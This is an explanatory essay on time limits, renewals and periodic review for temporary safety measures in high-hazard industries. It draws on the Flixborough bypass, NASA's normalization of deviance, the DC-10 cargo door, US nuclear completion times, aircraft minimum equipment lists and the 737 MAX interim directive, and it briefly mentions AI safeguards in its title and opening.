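# Time limits and periodic review for temporary safety measures in high-hazard industries, and for AI safeguards

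## What a temporary safety measure is and why it tends to stay

A temporary safety measure stands in for a missing, failed or unfinished safeguard until a permanent fix is in place. Examples include a guard patrolling a corridor because the smoke detectors are broken, and a clamp on a leaking pipe. Chemical works, nuclear power stations, airlines and pipeline companies rely on such measures because otherwise they would have to stop work whenever a part failed. But a stopgap can easily stay in place longer than anyone intended. The two main ways regulators try to prevent this are setting an end date and requiring somebody to reapprove the measure at intervals. Companies that develop AI systems, which sometimes add safeguards in a hurry, face the same problem.

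### The bypass at Flixborough

British engineers still study a pipe that the chemical company Nypro (UK) fitted at its works near Flixborough, in the east of England, in the spring of 1974. After the pipe failed, the government appointed a court of inquiry, which heard 173 witnesses. The Department of Employment published the court's findings as *The Flixborough disaster* (1975).

The works made caprolactam, the raw material for a type of nylon. One section passed cyclohexane, a liquid much like petrol, through six reactors in series at 155°C and a pressure of 8.8 kg/cm² (atmospheric pressure is about 1). On the evening of 27 March staff found cyclohexane leaking from the fifth reactor, and by morning they had found a crack about six feet long. An earlier stopgap had caused this crack, which then led to another stopgap. Nypro had treated small leaks by spraying them with cooling water, and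 nitrates in the water had corroded the steel.

Managers met that morning and decided to remove the reactor, connect the fourth to the sixth with a pipe, and restart. Only the area engineer was seriously worried about restarting before anyone knew why the steel had cracked or had examined the other five reactors. Nobody present saw the connection as more than routine plumbing, and they mainly discussed how to resume production as quickly as possible. The court's account of the meeting includes no date for removing the pipe.

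The openings were 28 inches wide, and the largest suitable pipe on site was 20 inches. Because the reactors stood at different heights, fitters welded three lengths into a dog-leg and bolted it between two bellows, the flexible sleeves that let pipework expand. Engineers checked that the pipe could carry the flow and that a straight pipe could hold the pressure. They did not calculate the forces on the bent pipe, where a thrust of about 38 tonnes tended to buckle the pipe and shear the bellows. Their only drawing was in chalk on the workshop floor. Nobody consulted the bellows maker's guide, which ruled out such an arrangement without proper support. The area engineer had sketched supports, but nobody built them, and the pipe rested on scaffold poles. The leak test went to 9 kg/cm², below the 11 kg/cm² at which the safety valves opened. The court thought that a test to the British Standard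 would almost certainly have broken the assembly and so averted the disaster. The job took less than four days from meeting to restart.

The bypass then ran for two months without trouble. Many people glanced at it but nobody inspected it closely, though one witness noticed that the pipe seemed to lift slightly off its supports under pressure. The company shut the plant down on 29 May because of a leak elsewhere and restarted it on 1 June. The court concluded that the pipe was exposed that day to harsher conditions than ever before, though none that a careful operator would have avoided. The pipe ruptured, and the escaping vapour exploded at 4.53 pm. The explosion killed 28 people on the site, 18 of them in the control room. It injured 36 more and damaged 1,821 houses. The court conceded that a rupture at those pressures was unlikely, but it accepted that explanation because the alternative,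 in which a smaller pipe burst first, required a chain of unlikely events.

An end date alone would not have saved the plant, because the assembly could have failed on any day after the restart. A three-month limit would have expired a month after the disaster. The most serious errors were made when the assembly was approved. Mundy (2024), in *How Management of Change Failures Contributed to the Disaster*, classifies them as failures of what engineers now call management of change, the formal control of alterations to a plant, which few people in the industry appreciated in 1974. An end date or a review could have required somebody competent to re-examine the assembly. The shutdown of 29 May was an opportunity to do this, since the pressure was down and the section was cool, but nobody was required to do so.

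### The terms

Engineers would call the Flixborough pipe a temporary modification. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Modifications to Nuclear Power Plants* (2022) covers both temporary and permanent modifications. The pipe was also a temporary safety measure, since it replaced the reactor's steel wall in containing the cyclohexane, but it was inadequate. The US nuclear regulator calls a temporary safety measure a *compensatory measure*. One example is a fire watch, a person who patrols an area where fire protection is out of order.

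Imagining Nypro under a stricter regime helps explain the other terms. The *permanent fix* is the repair, redesign or replacement that makes the temporary measure unnecessary, in this case a new fifth reactor or a properly engineered connection. If an inspector allows the pipe for thirty days, that is the *time limit*, the longest period for which the company may rely on the measure without a new decision. If the company asks for thirty more days and the inspector agrees, that decision is a *renewal*. If an engineer checks every week whether the pipe still works, whether the plant still needs it, and whether the new reactor is on its way, that is *periodic review*. An operator can have either a time limit or periodic reviews without the other.

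(Nuclear engineers also speak of a "periodic safety review", which is a much larger exercise. In draft guidance from the IAEA it means a reassessment of an entire plant against current standards, including the accumulated effects of ageing and modifications, on top of routine reviews.)

A *sunset clause* ends a permission, a rule or a law on a stated date unless someone acts to renew it. The *default on expiry* is what happens if nobody decides anything by that date. Depending on this default, Nypro's thirty-day limit could be hard or soft. Under a *hard limit*, the permission ends after thirty days and Nypro must shut the section down. Under a *soft limit*, Nypro only has to send the inspector a letter explaining the delay.

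### Two things that can expire

Putting an end date on the permission to run without a full safeguard has nearly the opposite effect of putting one on the safeguard itself or on the rule that requires it.

Suppose a nuclear plant has permission to run with a damaged fire barrier and a duty to keep a fire watch in its place. If the permission ends on 30 June, the plant must by then repair the barrier, stop running, or make a case for more time. If the duty ends on 30 June, the plant can end the watch while the barrier is still damaged. The same document could set both dates, so a drafter who writes only that "the arrangement expires on 30 June" hasn't specified whether the permission or the duty ends.

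Who has to act also depends on whether a permission or a protective rule is expiring. An operator whose permission is about to lapse has to act, and has the strongest reason to do so and usually the most information. If a protective rule is about to lapse, its supporters have to secure a decision in time, while opponents need only wait. The US programme for securing chemical plants against attack lapsed in this way. Legislators accept this risk partly because a temporary law is easier to pass than a permanent one, and the alternative may be no rule at all.

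### Why stopgaps last

The Department of Employment's court of inquiry into Flixborough found no sign that Nypro put production before safety, and it cleared the managers of knowingly taking a hazardous course. But it thought the wish to resume production had led them to overlook the hazard. An explanation of why temporary measures stay in place therefore has to apply even when the people involved are conscientious.

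Temporary measures tend to stay partly because a repair takes money and lost output now, while the risk of waiting builds up gradually. Suppose, using invented figures, that a permanent fix costs £1 million and the stopgap adds a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of an accident costing £500 million. The expected loss from the extra risk is about £42,000 a month. Waiting a month only postpones the £1 million, which saves £5,000 at 6 per cent annual interest, so on these figures even a purely selfish owner should repair at once. But a manager who compares the £42,000 with the full £1 million will wait, and will make the same choice the next month. After two years the expected loss has reached £1 million, and the repair still has to be paid for. Real owners have a further reason to wait, because part of the loss from an accident falls on workers and neighbours.

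A record without accidents also reassures people. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *System Effects*, describes how the US space agency NASA lost two space shuttles after flying for years with faults that everybody there knew about. When people see equipment depart from its expected performance and no harm follows, they come to treat the departure as normal and acceptable. Vaughan calls this the *normalization of deviance*. On the shuttle Challenger, the fault was in the O-rings, the rubber seals between sections of the booster rockets. Hot gas had eroded these seals on earlier flights.

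The process was gradual. Engineers found damage, analysed it and judged the shuttle safe to fly, and the shuttle came back. That first decision became the precedent for the next, so reviewers compared new damage with what they had last accepted instead of with the original design. In the words of Vaughan's 1996 book, as quoted by the University of Chicago Press, each departure "was redefined as an acceptable risk". The warning signs were hard to interpret at the time. Damage on one flight would be followed by little or none on the next, which suggested that the latest remedy had worked. Some incidents were so odd that nobody expected a repeat, while others became so frequent that they seemed to prove the machine was behaving as predicted. NASA did halt flights for faults that plainly threatened the vehicle, such as a cracked fuel duct, but the ambiguous problems remained.

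A run without failures can be weak evidence of safety. The space shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss before the Challenger disaster. If the true chance of losing a shuttle had been 1 in 25 on every flight, there would have been about a 38 per cent chance of 24 safe returns in a row (0.96 multiplied by itself 24 times). Two months without a failure are even weaker evidence, since a pipe with a 10 per cent chance of failing each month has an 81 per cent chance of surviving both. A record also covers only the conditions that have occurred. The Flixborough pipe failed in the harshest conditions it had been exposed to. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that before Challenger's last launch, engineers advised against flying below 53°F, based on data from earlier flights. The temperature at liftoff was 36°F, and seven people died.

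Vaughan studied recurring damage to a machine rather than formally approved stopgaps. It seems safe to infer that her account also applies to temporary measures, because each is a known departure from the design from its first day and someone has already approved it.

The people responsible for a temporary measure also leave or change jobs. Nypro's works engineer had left early in 1974 and the company had not replaced him. An electrical engineer, whom the court considered unqualified for the role, was coordinating the department. The area engineer who had worried about the restart was overloaded. On 1 May, halfway through the life of the bypass, the manager of that part of the plant handed over to his deputy, whom the court does not list among those at the March meeting. According to Vaughan, newcomers tend either to take over an arrangement without questioning it or to object, hear the reasoning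 behind it, and go along. By then the stopgap is part of the plant they inherited, and nobody is responsible for finishing the permanent fix.

The last cause concerns the regulator, and these two cases offer only indirect evidence for it. An official who orders a shutdown has to answer for lost output and wages, and if the order prevents an accident, nobody will know. Nypro was the only producer of caprolactam in the United Kingdom, so an order to stop would have affected far more than one company. No inspector had to decide whether to give one, because the regulations on modifying steam boilers did not cover pressure systems full of hazardous chemicals. NASA's internal safety office depended on the agency for its money and authority, and the outside safety panel inspected only at long intervals. A formal, adversarial review in four tiers examined the risks before each launch, but it approved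 flight after flight because its members relied on the project teams for information. After foam debris destroyed the shuttle Columbia in 2003, again with seven deaths, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that a "pattern of acceptance" had prevailed throughout the organisation.

### What a time limit should change

The case for time limits rests on four claims, one for each of these causes, and all four can turn out false.

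1. A hard limit puts a price on delay. Once the permission has an end date, waiting leads to a shutdown on a known day, and the manager's monthly comparison changes. If this is right, operators with a limit should finish repairs sooner than operators without one, and many repairs should come just before the date. If renewals are cheap, neither should happen.

2. Renewal reopens the original decision. The operator has to show why the measure is still acceptable, and "nothing has happened so far" should not be enough. One would then expect reviewers to refuse or shorten some requests. A system that grants every request looks much like NASA's launch reviews.

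3. A date gives the fix an owner. Somebody has to sign the request for more time and explain what has become of the repair, even if the people who approved the stopgap have left.

4. The default on expiry relieves the regulator of the hardest decision. Under a hard limit the plant stops unless an official acts, so nobody has to order the shutdown. The doubt about this claim is that the cost of stopping has not gone away. As the date approaches, the operator will ask for an extension, and the official who can grant one is under the same pressure as before.

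## Deciding whether a temporary measure may be used at all

An end date cannot make an unsound measure safe, as the temporary pipe at Flixborough showed. Before setting an end date, the person approving a temporary measure therefore has to decide whether the facility should operate with it even for a day.

### What the approver needs to know

The approver should start with what the missing safeguard did, which is often more than its name suggests. A smoke detector monitors a room continuously, and in some buildings it also closes fire doors or starts sprinklers. If a guard checks the room once an hour instead, a fire that starts just after a visit can burn for most of an hour with nobody there to close the doors. An approver who writes down only "detector broken, guard provided" will miss both gaps.

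The approver also needs to know why the company can't restore the safeguard now, for example because a part takes twelve weeks to arrive. Saying that nobody has ordered the part only describes the problem.

Another option is to stop operating. Almost every operator can say that stopping would cost money, so if that were reason enough to continue, almost any temporary measure would be justified. The approver has to compare that cost with the risk that remains under the temporary measure, and consider who bears each. Sometimes stopping seriously harms the people the safeguard protects, as when a fire authority closes a block of flats.

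Finally, the approver should know what the permanent fix is, who is responsible for it, and whether that person has the money to complete it. If the fix lacks an owner or a budget, the company is in effect proposing to rely on the temporary measure indefinitely, and the approver should judge the proposal on that basis.

### Who approves

US chemical plants approve their own temporary changes under 29 CFR 1910.119, the process safety standard of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator. Paragraph (l) requires written procedures for any change to equipment, chemicals or methods except a "replacement in kind". Before making a change, the company must address its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, any new operating instructions, the time period needed for the change, and who must authorise it. The company must also train the affected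 workers before restarting.

The rule leaves much to the company. It sets no maximum period for a temporary change, and paragraph (l) doesn't require anyone outside the company to see the decision. Under a separate paragraph, the company must correct defective equipment either before using it again or "in a safe and timely manner" while taking the steps needed to run safely. The rule gives no test for choosing between these options. In an advisory appendix, OSHA warns that "Temporary changes have caused a number of catastrophes over the years" and recommends that companies set a time limit and monitor it. Companies must audit their own compliance every three years, so a temporary change could begin and end between audits.

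In the US, the nuclear regulator approves a plant's fire protection programme in advance, including the compensatory measures for particular failures, so when a detector fails, the operator can start a fire watch at once without asking. In other cases the regulator must agree first, as when an employer that can't meet a new OSHA standard in time applies for a temporary variance.

The case for self-approval is that the company knows its plant and can act the same day, while regulators have too few people to examine every change. Fire services in England inspect about 3 to 4 per cent of the premises they regulate each year, concentrating on the riskier ones, according to the FAQs to the National Fire Chiefs Council's *Simultaneous Evacuation Guidance*. The objection is that the managers who approve the measure would lose production by refusing it.

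Prior approval brings in somebody who loses no production if the plant shuts down, but the delay can be dangerous. If the plant keeps running while an official considers its request for a fire watch, the corridor with the failed detector has no guard either. The nuclear arrangement avoids this because the regulator judges the substitute before the failure, when nobody is waiting to restart. This works only for failures that somebody foresaw, and an improvised design such as the Flixborough bypass would not be on any list of approved substitutes. For improvised designs, the better rule seems to be prior approval by somebody independent, with the equipment shut down until they decide.

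### A last-resort test for blocks of flats

After the Grenfell Tower fire of June 2017, it emerged that many other buildings had similar combustible cladding, and English fire chiefs had to write a test for whether a temporary measure could be used. Most British blocks of flats rely on a "stay put" strategy, in which walls, floors and doors should contain a fire in one flat long enough for everybody else to remain safely at home. Combustible cladding can defeat this strategy by carrying fire up the outside of the building. Residents then need to leave together, but many of these blocks have no common alarm to alert them.

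The usual stopgap is a *waking watch*, in which trained people patrol the building day and night and alert the residents if they find a fire. The NFCC's *Guidance to support a temporary change to a simultaneous evacuation strategy* (2022) allows this kind of measure only when the building poses a significant and immediate risk to residents, it can't support a stay put strategy, and the only alternative is for the authorities to prohibit its use immediately.

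To reach that point, the owner must have found several other options insufficient:

- The existing strategy. A competent person has to review the fire risk assessment and conclude that residents can no longer safely stay put.
- Immediate repair. If the owner can remove the hazard straight away, that takes priority over any interim measure.
- An automatic alarm. The NFCC considers a common fire alarm more reliable than a patrol and often cheaper. Installing one generally takes a few months, however, so a patrol is justified only if the danger is too pressing to wait. Even then the owner should consider simpler temporary alarms.

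The patrol must also be fast enough. In buildings with the most dangerous cladding, it should generally take no more than 10 to 15 minutes after finding a fire to alert everyone who needs to leave and start the evacuation. This limit determines how many people the owner has to hire. The owner should notify the fire service and, within a month, produce a plan for moving away from the patrol, with costs, timeframes and a procurement process.

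The month matters because a patrol that passes the last-resort test on the first day can soon stop meeting it. The patrol is the only alternative to closure while no alarm is available, but not once the owner could have installed one.

The building's "responsible person", usually the owner or manager, makes the decision. Until 2006, British law required the fire service to set the level of fire safety in certain premises and issue certificates. A 2005 order then moved the duty to those who control the building, though the fire service can still prohibit its use. The hardship of evacuation is a serious argument against closing the building. The NFCC cites a 2018 review of the Chalcots Estate evacuation, which found that residents may have to leave at short notice, pay for two homes at once, and live far from work, school and family.

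Owners probably did not apply the test strictly. The fourth edition responded to concerns that owners and their assessors were not acting proportionately or taking the right steps before changing strategy. The guidance is also advice rather than law, although an owner who skips a step still has a legal duty to keep residents safe.

### The DC-10 cargo door

The McDonnell Douglas DC-10 shows that a regulator's agreement is not enough either if it binds nobody. The DC-10 was a large three-engined airliner that competed with models from Boeing and Lockheed. Many people believed the market could not support all three, so McDonnell Douglas could lose sales if a safety problem became public.

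The weak point was the rear cargo door. An electric motor closed its latches. A baggage handler then pulled down an outside handle, which was supposed to slide locking pins behind the latches and close a small vent door. If the latches had not closed fully, the pins would not fit, the handle would not go down, and the vent door would stay open, which would stop the aircraft from holding pressure.

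On 12 June 1972, a handler in Detroit could not close the cargo door handle of an American Airlines DC-10 normally, so he forced it with his knee. The door blew off near Windsor, Ontario, at about 11,750 feet. Air rushed out of the hold, and the higher pressure in the cabin above broke the floor, damaging the control cables that ran through it to the tail and rear engine. The crew managed to land. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1973) records 11 minor injuries among the 67 people aboard. Tests showed that about 120 pounds of force on the handle could bend the mechanism enough to make the door look locked when it was not, and to turn off the warning light in the cockpit.

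Three operators had already reported failures of the latch motors. Thirteen days earlier, McDonnell Douglas had responded with a *service bulletin*, a manufacturer's recommendation to airlines, advising heavier wiring for the motors. American had not yet done the work and was not required to.

On 6 July, the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations A-72-97 & 98* (1972) asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, to require two changes. The first was a lock that made it impossible to close the handle unless the pins were engaged, and the second was a set of vents between the cabin and the hold, so that losing a door would not break the floor. The head of the FAA replied the next day that airlines were carrying out 100-hour checks of the door system and would complete two service bulletins within 300 hours. He was considering further changes, but said full venting might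 not be feasible. His letter, which the NTSB reprinted, gave no date for either of the changes the board had asked for, so the checks were in effect a temporary safety measure with no deadline for the permanent fix.

The regulator had a stronger tool, the *airworthiness directive*, which airlines must obey by law. According to the FAA's account, its staff had drafted an emergency directive on the door. McDonnell Douglas proposed issuing service bulletins and running its own campaign to modify the fleet instead, and the head of the agency accepted. The FAA calls this unprecedented for such a large and urgent safety problem. Many airlines did the work voluntarily.

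One of the new bulletins called for a support plate that would stop anyone from forcing the handle. A DC-10 that went to Turkish Airlines left the factory without this plate, although the maintenance records showed that McDonnell Douglas had fitted it. Somebody had started the related work on the locking tube but not finished it, and the locking pins and warning switch were out of adjustment. French investigators found in tests that a door in this condition could close without unusual force, so it may have been easier to close wrongly than the door on the Detroit aircraft.

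On 3 March 1974 that aircraft stopped at Orly airport in Paris en route to London. A strike at British Airways had sent many extra passengers to the flight, and 216 boarded there. The man who closed the cargo door noticed nothing wrong. Nobody checked the pins through the small window provided, which was too narrow for easy inspection. About ten minutes after take-off, the door came off at around 11,000 feet. The floor collapsed, six passengers fell from the aircraft with their seats, and the crew lost control. The aircraft hit the forest of Ermenonville 77 seconds later. All 346 people aboard died, according to the Aviation Safety Network's *Accident McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10 TC-JAV, Sunday 3 March 1974*. The passengers over Windsor in 1972 had survived partly because so many seats were empty. The French air accident bureau, BEA, contrasts the lightly loaded cabin floor on that flight with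 the heavily loaded one in 1974.

Four days after the crash, the regulator issued a directive by telegram ordering every DC-10 operator to carry out the bulletins. Two weeks after that, it required a redesigned lock. A later directive covered the floors of all the wide-body airliners then in service. The regulator could issue an order within days, so the time needed to do so was clearly not the obstacle in 1972.

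It is less certain whether a directive in 1972 would have prevented the crash. The French commission of inquiry recommended using directives "whatever the financial repercussions" whenever safety is at serious risk. The FAA agrees that a directive conveys the most urgency and reaches the most people, but it doubts that one would have saved this aircraft, because the records already showed the work as complete. That is a fair point about the support plate, since only somebody who opened up the door would have seen that it was missing.

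The doubt doesn't extend to the floor, because no false record hid its lack of adequate vents. The French commission found that nobody had carried out the measures proposed against sudden decompression. But the draft directive, as the FAA describes it, dealt with the door, so issuing it unchanged would have left the floor as it was. The regulator had accepted a substitute that made a door failure less likely but did nothing about the consequences. Commercial pressure probably made the substitute easier to accept, because a voluntary campaign spared the manufacturer a public order. The voluntary campaign also left the regulator with no legal duty to enforce if an airline did the work late or badly.

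### A minimum approval record

OSHA's advisory appendix suggests a form for approving changes that covers the purpose, technical basis, safety considerations, revised procedures, training, inspection before startup, duration and authorisation. For a temporary safety measure, the form also needs to record what the substitute leaves uncovered, the alternatives, the owner and budget of the permanent fix, and a physical check by someone other than the installer.

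The plant and figures in the record below are invented. The plant, the Tarn Lane works, stores a flammable solvent. Its tank 4 has a *trip*, a device that automatically closes the inlet valve if the tank becomes too full. The trip failed a test on 29 May.

| Item | Entry for Tarn Lane, 1 June |
|---|---|
| Missing safeguard | The trip on tank 4, which closes the inlet valve at 90 per cent full, day or night, without human action. |
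| Why the site cannot restore it now | The maker has stopped selling the control unit. A replacement system takes 12 weeks to arrive, and no sister site has a spare. |
| Temporary measure | A trained operator stands at the tank during every transfer with a radio and a hand-operated valve. Staff fill the tank to 70 per cent instead of the usual 85. |
| What it does not cover | The operator may be distracted or misread the gauge, could not reach the valve through a cloud of vapour, and would be close to any fire. |
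| Remaining risk | About once in ten years a transfer runs on past its stopping point. The trip would then fail 1 time in 100, and the operator perhaps 1 time in 10. Overflows therefore go from one in 1,000 years to one in 100. |
| Why not stop, or do something else | Stopping costs £30,000 a day in lost output, which the site considers out of proportion to the added risk over a short period. Supplying the plant directly from road tankers would need 40 extra hose connections a week, each of which could leak. |
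| Permanent fix | A new trip and valve motor, due on 24 August, with installation and testing complete by 31 August. |
| Owner and budget | The maintenance manager. The site director has released £90,000, and the manager placed the order on 1 June. |
| Check before use | The process safety engineer watched a trial transfer at the tank and timed the closing of the hand valve. |
| Binding condition | No transfer takes place without the trained operator at the tank. The shift supervisor cannot waive this. |
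| Approval | The production manager proposes. The process safety engineer, who does not report to production, approves. |
| End date | Blank. No transfer may start until the approver enters one. |

The repair will take 13 weeks, but the plant may run on the temporary measure only for as long as the risk justifies. If that is less than 13 weeks, the site will have to find a better substitute or stop using the tank before the new trip arrives.

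## Setting the length: from a risk estimate to a date

To set the end date for Tarn Lane, the approver needs to know how much more likely an accident is while the temporary measure is in place, and how much extra likelihood the site may accept before it has to stop. Engineers call the period a facility spends at the higher risk its *time at risk*.

### The arithmetic

The added risk of one episode is the rise in accident frequency multiplied by the time at risk:

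added risk = (frequency with the temporary measure − normal frequency) × time at risk

To get a time limit, the approver turns this round:

longest time = limit on added risk ÷ rise in frequency

Suppose a regulator accepts an added chance of one in a million per episode. If a failed safeguard raises the frequency of a serious accident by 1 in 100,000 a year, the plant reaches the limit after a tenth of a year, or 36.5 days. If the rise is 5 in 100,000 a year, it has 7.3 days. (Multiplying is an approximation, but a very close one when the chances are this small.)

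Engineers can check the rise in frequency against failure records and argue about it. The limit can't be calculated, because it is a decision about how much danger to accept. It also depends on the accident, since almost nobody would accept the same chance of a reactor core melting as of a storage tank overflowing.

The arithmetic has a serious weakness when permissions can be renewed. Take the plant with 36.5 days. On the last day its managers ask for 36.5 more, and show correctly that the new period adds only one in a million. They do this until they have had ten periods in a row. Every request passes the test, yet the plant has now run for a full year with the safeguard missing, and the added risk is one in 100,000, ten times the limit. The mistake is to restart the clock at each renewal. If the approver counts from the day the safeguard failed, the plant has nothing left at the first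 renewal, and its managers have to offer something new, such as a better substitute that lowers the rise. (A cap on the number of renewals is a cruder way to the same end.)

### Completion times at US nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses this arithmetic, within limits. A reactor's licence includes technical specifications, which list the equipment that has to work while the reactor runs. When a listed component fails, the operator has a fixed *completion time* to restore it, often 72 hours or seven days, and otherwise normally has to shut the reactor down. Operators also use this time for planned maintenance, taking working components out of service after assessing the risk, according to the *CRM Tutorial* (2026) from EPRI, the US power industry's research institute.

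Many operators have wanted longer completion times. The NRC judges such requests using Regulatory Guide 1.177, whose second revision it announced in *An Approach for Plant-Specific, Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2021). For a single outage, the NRC regards an added chance of core damage as small if it is below one in a million. The limit is one in ten million for accidents that would release a lot of radioactivity before people nearby could get away. An operator who meets both limits still has to satisfy the NRC on engineering grounds, for instance by showing that enough independent layers of protection remain.

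That procedure changes the fixed time in the licence. The NRC's *License Amendment Request for Adoption of TSTF-505, Revision 1*, a model application for plants, sets out a newer programme under which an operator can calculate a time for each failure as it happens, called a *risk-informed completion time*. Staff run a computer model of the plant as it is that day, including anything else that is out of service, and divide the limit by the rise in the frequency of core damage. If a second component fails a week later, they have to recalculate, and the time usually gets shorter.

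The limit here is looser, at one in 100,000 per episode, and in exchange the operator must take extra precautions once the added risk passes one in a million. There is also a *backstop*, a fixed maximum of 30 days from when the operator first entered the condition, which applies even if the calculation allows longer.

| Rise in core damage frequency, per year | Time at a limit of 1 in a million | Time at a limit of 1 in 100,000 | Time after the 30-day backstop |
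|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 36.5 days | 365 days | 30 days |
| 5 in 100,000 | 7.3 days | 73 days | 30 days |
| 5 in 10,000 | 17.5 hours | 7.3 days | 7.3 days |

The backstop sets the time limit whenever the calculated rise in risk is below about 1.2 in 10,000 a year, so it restricts the operator most where the calculated risk is lowest. Without it, a component whose loss adds one in a million a year could stay broken for ten years, by which time the plant would in effect have a different design that nobody had approved as a design. Low results also deserve the most suspicion, because the model can give the same low number for a component that is unimportant and for one that prevents an accident the model leaves out. A fixed maximum limits the harm from such an error even if nobody has found it.

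The NRC has been wary of the programme. In November 2016, NRC staff suspended their approval of the model version then in use, and the industry's task force submitted a revised one after a series of public meetings. Under a May 2026 inspection procedure (NRC, 2026), inspectors check plants' use of these calculated times and, in some cases, look more closely at how the operator keeps its risk model consistent with the plant.

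### Fixed classes for aircraft

An airline mechanic who finds a failed instrument a few hours before a flight can't run a risk model, so aviation regulators have the risk assessed in advance. The manufacturer of each aircraft type draws up a *master minimum equipment list* of the items that may be out of order at takeoff, and the regulator approves it. Each airline then writes its own minimum equipment list, which may be stricter than the master list but not looser.

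Each item on the list has a class, which sets the *rectification interval*, the time allowed for repair. The interval is counted in consecutive calendar days, starting the day after the fault is found.

| Class | Time for repair | Longest time with an extension |
|---|---|---|
| A | As stated in the item's own entry | No extension under the airline's procedure |
| B | 3 days | 6 days |
| C | 10 days | 20 days |
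| D | 120 days | 240 days |

The manufacturer proposes the class and must justify it. It considers what the item does, what else on board can do the same job, and what would happen if the aircraft left without it and the next most serious failure then occurred in flight. An item that matters little, or has several backups, can go into class D. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) publishes model entries for common items. Its *ED Decision 2014/004/R* (2014) puts the autopilot in class C for aircraft outside commercial air transport. The crew may fly without a working autopilot if it has been deactivated so that it can't engage in flight and the planned operation doesn't require one.

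When the interval runs out, the aircraft may fly only if the airline has repaired the fault or properly extended the interval. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *ORO.MLR.105 Minimum equipment list*, which came from EU law, lets an airline with an approved procedure extend a class B, C or D interval once, by no more than its original length. The airline may do so only when events outside its control prevented the repair, and it must notify the authority and plan the repair for the earliest opportunity. In *AMC1 ORO.MLR.105(f) Minimum equipment list*, the authority also expects the airline to name the person who controls these extensions and to train the staff who authorise them.

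Classes are easy to apply, and the people who set the intervals were not trying to get a particular flight off the ground. But classes are coarse, because two class C items both get ten days even if one adds much more risk than the other. They also handle combinations of faults badly, because each interval assumes that most of the aircraft is working. EASA requires the master list to include guidance on several items failing together, but the captain and mechanics still have to judge the combination, whereas a nuclear operator would recalculate the risk. Like the nuclear regulator's approved substitutes, a list covers only foreseen faults, so it doesn't help with an unsuspected defect in the aircraft's design.

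### The 737 MAX between two crashes

The Boeing 737 MAX had such a defect. In October 2018, one flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). The aircraft had a flight control program called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The sensor was faulty, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly.

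The FAA responded with an airworthiness directive on 7 November, as FlightGlobal reported. Such directives are binding, and the agency had decided against issuing one in 1972 after a DC-10 lost its cargo door over Windsor. The new directive gave airlines three days to add instructions to the flight manual on how to recognise and stop an unwanted nose-down movement. It did not name MCAS, an omission that the House Transportation Committee discussed in its final report on the aircraft.

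The instructions were a temporary safety measure that relied on two pilots reacting quickly to stop the existing software from flying the aircraft into the sea. The permanent fix was new software, which Boeing had not yet finished. The directive was explicitly an interim action, but it set no date by which airlines had to install the new software or stop flying.

About a month after the crash, FAA staff predicted at least 15 more fatal crashes over the lifetime of a fleet of 4,800 aircraft if nobody corrected the flaw, according to Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* (2019). For this estimate, the agency assumed that 99 crews in 100 would react correctly within ten seconds, according to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019). The aircraft kept flying until March 2019, when an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after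 takeoff, killing all 157 people on board, and regulators grounded the type.

The estimate of 15 crashes, which politicians and reporters made much of, is easy to misread. It assumes that nobody ever fixes the software, which the FAA never proposed. The estimate was strong evidence that the aircraft needed a fix. But the question that mattered in December 2018 was whether the MAX could safely fly for some months until the fix was ready, and a total for the whole life of the fleet doesn't directly answer it. Answering it requires a crash rate, a period and a limit on acceptable risk.

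The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* gives the prediction as one crash every two or three years for the full fleet of 4,800 aircraft. Fewer than 400 were flying by March 2019, about a twelfth of that number, so the rate for those aircraft was roughly one crash in 30 years. Suppose the FAA had accepted a 1 in 100 chance of another crash before the fix (an invented limit that many passengers would call far too high). The time at risk would then be 0.3 years, or about 110 days, which runs from early December to late March and includes the date of the Ethiopian crash.

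On the same figures, the chance of a crash in the three months after the analysis was a little under 1 per cent. So the FAA was either extremely unlucky or badly wrong about the rate. One more crash isn't enough to show which, but the assumption about pilots is an obvious possible error. If 1 crew in 10 failed to react in time, instead of 1 in 100, the same calculation would predict 150 crashes and reduce the 110 days to 11. The FAA had just seen one crew fail, and it needed evidence on how real crews behaved with alarms sounding and the nose dropping.

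Steve Dickson, who became head of the FAA after both crashes, later defended the decision, telling the House committee that the agency had thought the emergency directive was sufficient, according to Aerospace America. But the estimate already assumed that nearly every crew would react correctly. If the directive was the reason for that assumption, it can't also be a reason to think the true risk was lower than the estimate. Good Morning America reported that the committee's preliminary findings accused Boeing and the FAA of having "gambled with the public's safety". That seems a fair criticism of the missing end date, but less fair if it means that the FAA knowingly accepted 15 crashes.

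A panel of the US National Academies later reviewed the FAA's method and made 13 recommendations. The Columbian reported that the FAA declined to discuss the December 2018 analysis with the panel. FLYING's *Report Finds Gaps in FAA Risk Assessment After 737 Max Problems* lists insufficient training and expertise among the weaknesses. Better-trained analysts might well have questioned the 99 in 100 figure, but somebody would still have had to turn their answer into a date.

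### Are the frequencies good enough?

The MAX case raises the objection that nobody knows accident frequencies well enough to derive a date from them. If the true rise in risk could be ten times higher or lower than the estimate, the 36.5-day limit could be anywhere from about three and a half days to a year.

An improvised piece of equipment such as the Flixborough bypass has no failure records, so any failure frequency would be a guess, and a calculation based on it shouldn't be used to justify running the equipment for even a week. Estimates are more reliable for ordinary components with a long history, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the UK nuclear regulator, expects operators to deal openly with the uncertainty that remains. Its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014) asks them to use best estimates where they can and cautious assumptions where they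 can't, and to test how far the answer depends on those assumptions.

The approver can easily apply that test to a time limit by asking the engineers for both their best estimate and the highest rise in risk they consider plausible, then working out a date from each. If the earlier date still leaves enough time for the repair, the uncertainty doesn't affect the decision. If only the later date does, the approver can grant the shorter period and ask for better evidence before considering a longer one. A range too wide to be useful is a reason to use a fixed class or a backstop instead, or to stop.

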